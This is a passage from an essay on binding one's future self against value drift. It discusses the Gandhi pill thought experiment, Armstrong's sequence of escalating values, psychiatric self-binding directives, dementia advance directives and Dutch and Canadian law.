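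Averaging is harder to interpret when the choice determines which selves will exist. If the friend's threat keeps Gandhi at five pills, there will never be a man who has taken 100, and it is unclear why that man's preferences should count. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. On his view, what is prudent for a person depends on how they feel about a life while leading it, not on how they would have felt about a life they never lead.

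Suppose a man would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 9 if he married, but would rate marriage at 5 and single life at 3 if he stayed single. Bykvist's view compares the rating he would give each life while living it, so it favors marriage, 4 to 3, although he will regret it bitterly. Averaging the ratings of both possible selves equally gives marriage 4.5 and single life 6, which favors staying single.

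Bykvist's view has the disturbing result that prudence seems to favor Gandhi's taking all the pills. If he takes them quickly, he will live most of his remaining life with the values he has when he stops. With a drift of 0.07 per pill, he would value his position at about 3.4 if he stopped at five pills and at 100 if he took them all. But Bykvist is writing only about prudence, and the main objection to taking them all is that Gandhi would be killing people, who have a claim against it whatever he prefers at any stage. Their claim is also a reason to doubt that a dispute about harm to others is only a matter of dividing influence fairly between selves.

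Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, raises the more general difficulty that two situations can fit the same formal model of changing preferences but seem to call for different strategies. The woman's figures would be the same whether she came to value the gift less because she had watched the charity waste money for thirty years or because she had grown used to spending on herself. She should probably be free to change her mind in the first case, while a bond looks more reasonable in the second. The choice depends on how her values changed, which the figures don't show.

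### When every step looks like an improvement

In Alexander's story, Gandhi clearly changes for the worse. Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) reverses the story with a series of steps that each look like moral progress. Armstrong was criticising the idea that people should trust the values they would reach if they knew more and became more like the people they wish to be.

Armstrong starts by wanting to care more about other people. The resulting Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above animals and cares equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience poorly defined and includes every living thing. Armstrong 5 finds life poorly defined too, because of cases such as viruses, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong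 6 reasons that there may be beauty in anything, and values everything. Armstrong 7 is dismayed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis.

Each of these men became the person his predecessor wanted to be, without being drugged or tempted, yet the first would still do anything to stop the last. Armstrong doesn't think this path is inevitable, but because it is possible, he wants his starting values to prevail in any large conflict. He gives the last man's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since he says torture could make him accept any values at all, and those would have grown out of his own too.

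Some of his readers thought this would also rule out good changes. One imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to support rights for black people because rights for women would come next, which seems absurd to him. Another compared Armstrong to children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and look for a way to avoid growing up. A person who refuses every change that leads somewhere shocking will avoid some disasters, but will also miss any improvement they can't yet recognise.

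The first of these readers still thought that something had gone wrong in Armstrong's sequence, and looked for the error in the reasoning at each step. That reasoning certainly has gaps. For example, the line between sentient and non-sentient creatures may be vague without all living things being equally sentient, just as there may be no exact moment when day becomes night. Someone checking each step could stop at the first bad argument without having to say whether the sequence's end point was acceptable.

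Another reader proposed that Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 should debate the change. If Armstrong 7 could convince Armstrong 1, the change would be legitimate. If Armstrong 4 could convince him but Armstrong 7 couldn't, he should go only as far as the arguments still persuaded him. A critic asked how anyone would distinguish persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation, and what would happen if the two men had different rules for a fair argument. The proposer replied that neither man could use a method the other would call manipulation if he knew all the facts, and accepted that a racist might then remain a racist.

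A third suggestion was to limit the distance from the starting values to two or three steps, which leaves some room for growth but not enough to reach anything horrifying. The person who had taken those steps could then raise or lower the limit. But this brings back Alexander's original problem, because the limit would shift as the person's values did.

### Directives for a future illness

People with a psychiatric illness sometimes write a self-binding directive, which sets the point in a future severe episode at which clinicians should treat them even if they refuse. The best-studied cases involve bipolar disorder, in which severe episodes tend to recur. People often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during an episode and regain it as they recover.

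The trigger for treatment is the hardest part of a directive to write. If clinicians have to wait until the person is dangerous, they may start too late to avoid the harm the directive was meant to prevent. If they act at the first sign of illness, they may overrule someone who can still make the decision. A directive could address both problems by listing warning signs from earlier episodes, such as several nights without sleep or sudden large purchases, and requiring an assessment of capacity when they appear. Treatment would be justified only if the assessment found that the person had lost capacity.

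*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes proposals to give capacity a smaller role in deciding whether to apply a directive. One would apply it whether or not the person could still decide. Others would base that decision on the level of risk, treat capacity as a matter of degree, or put the person's long-term values above those they hold when ill. If the person still had capacity, a directive of this last kind would resemble the nobleman's promise, with clinicians in the wife's place.

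In 2017, Gergel and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether it was a good idea for people to be able to insist that their care plan be followed even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said it definitely or probably was. The researchers then analysed the reasons given by 565 of these respondents, of whom 463 (82%) supported the idea, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against it.

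Among the supporters, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits, such as making sure they got treatment. Experience of compulsory treatment doesn't seem to have put people off, since 36% of the supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents. Some respondents described their ill self as a different person, much as the young nobleman described his later self.

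But 40% of the opponents said that their thinking when ill could be valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive and helped them move their life forward, and that no psychiatrist would believe this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The ambivalent respondents mostly had practical worries, such as that a person might change their mind while well and forget to update the directive.

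The survey had a response rate of only 5.6%, counting carers as well as patients, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most people were also presumably well when they completed it, so it mainly recorded the opinions of the selves who would do the binding. Their opinions are still worth more than the original Gandhi's would be, because many of them had been through several episodes and could compare how they felt during and afterwards. Gergel and colleagues also cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later judged their involuntary treatment justified.

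The academic debate has not settled on one model. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the reasons for and against such directives given in 50 articles. The researchers called for trials in practice, with help for people drafting a directive, capacity assessments and independent review, according to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*. Such trials could follow what happens when clinicians apply a directive, which a survey about the general idea can't do.

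Dutch law provides for these directives. Under the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, a patient and the clinician responsible for their care write down the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin and end. A court must still authorise the care. England and Wales have no equivalent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse treatments in advance, but it doesn't let them authorise treatment they later refuse while they still have capacity. The Mental Health Act 2025 provides for "advance choice documents", which record what a person wants if they become ill. Clinicians can take these documents into account, but the documents don't by themselves give them power to treat someone who refuses.

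Self-binding directives are easier to defend than a commitment meant to hold against gradual changes in one's values, because most people who write them expect to return to their current values within months. If the treatment was a mistake, they can say so and revise the directive before the next episode.

### Dementia

A person with advancing dementia won't return to their earlier outlook, so nobody can ask them afterwards whether the directive was right. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious condition she developed once she had dementia.

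Dworkin thinks they should follow it. He distinguishes a person's interest in pleasant experiences from their *critical interests*, which concern whether their life as a whole goes well by their own convictions. Margo still enjoys her days, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. On his account, her earlier view still stands because she hasn't replaced it.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents often don't know what living with dementia will be like, and may be wrong to expect misery. She argued that many have no settled convictions about how their lives as a whole should go, and that doctors should protect the interests of the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and may not remember why she wanted it to end.

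Dworkin's argument gives little support to the original Gandhi, because a man who has taken five pills can still consider his life as a whole. He has done so and reached a different view, as has the nobleman. If the earlier self has authority because the later one has lost the ability to judge, then ordinary drift in values doesn't give it any.

Dutch euthanasia law goes further than most in letting the earlier self decide. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express their wishes, though the other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may act on such a request from a patient with advanced dementia. The woman in that case had asked in writing for euthanasia when she thought the time was right. This trigger depended on her later self's judgment,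 so it failed when she lost the ability to make that judgment.

Doctors in the Netherlands have no duty to carry out these requests. Someone who fears that no doctor will act on a written request may feel they have to ask while they can still confirm it in person, and so lose time they would have valued.

A Canadian case shows how an unreliable directive can have this effect, although it involved cancer. Canadian law required patients to confirm their consent immediately before an assisted death. Audrey Parker, whose cancer had spread to her brain, said she had hoped to live until Christmas 2018. She had an assisted death on 1 November because she feared losing the capacity to consent. In 2021, Parliament allowed some people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable to waive the final confirmation.

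Dresser's and Parker's concerns conflict. Making directives easier to override protects a contented later self from an earlier one who misjudged her. But it also gives the earlier self a reason to act before the later one exists, which would leave the safeguard with no one to protect.

### Questions to ask before binding oneself

Someone deciding whether to bind themselves can ask what might later change their mind, and which of those reasons they would accept now. The nobleman might discover that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. His younger self would want to know this, so the document should allow for it. If he has only grown used to comfort, he has no reason that the young man would accept. Gandhi's pill likewise changes what he wants without giving him any new reasons.

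This question can be too strict for people who are learning to value something, like the music student. She can't yet judge the reasons she will later have, but she can judge whether she is acquiring them in a way she trusts, such as by listening and practising. She can also ask whether she would be free to stop if the course wasn't doing her any good. Neither check would have caught every error in Armstrong's sequence, but they distinguish her case from Gandhi's.

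It also helps to work out how much the selves disagree. The man at five pills assigns a value of −550 to ending at 100. If he is naive and would continue to 100, a bond at five gives him a better result even by his changed values, so the earlier self needs no special authority to bind him. The two selves conflict only if the later one could stop at seven or eight without help.

Someone also needs to be able to release the bond, or it will hold even when everyone agrees that it is a mistake. If the later self can release it alone, it hardly binds him. The nobleman chose his wife, who knew him well at both ages. But she loved the young man more than the older one, which could bias her against releasing him, and she stood to gain from keeping the estate, which could bias her toward it. Someone with no stake in the result might do better, especially if the earlier self has written down which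 changes should count. The woman of forty could place her savings with a trustee who may release them for a nurse but not for a boat.

Finally, the binder can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a person with bipolar disorder thinks that treating her too late would cost her 10 and that treating her needlessly would cost her 2. Her clinicians should start when the chance of a severe episode, p, satisfies

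10p > 2(1 − p),

which means when it is above one in six. If she finds compulsory treatment as bad as a late start, the threshold rises to one half. Only she can supply these figures, and she has to do so while well, so she should take into account how she felt about earlier treatment both at the time and afterwards.

For Gandhi, the answer depends on where he would stop without a bond. If he is far-sighted and would stop at seven, the bond spares the original Gandhi a loss of 0.4 but denies the man at five a gain of 0.44. The original should then impose it only if he is at least 52% confident that his own view of harm is the better one, and a small error about either man's values could change the decision. If the later Gandhis are naive, the original loses 902.5 without the bond, so he could seriously doubt his own values and still be right to hand his possessions to the friend.
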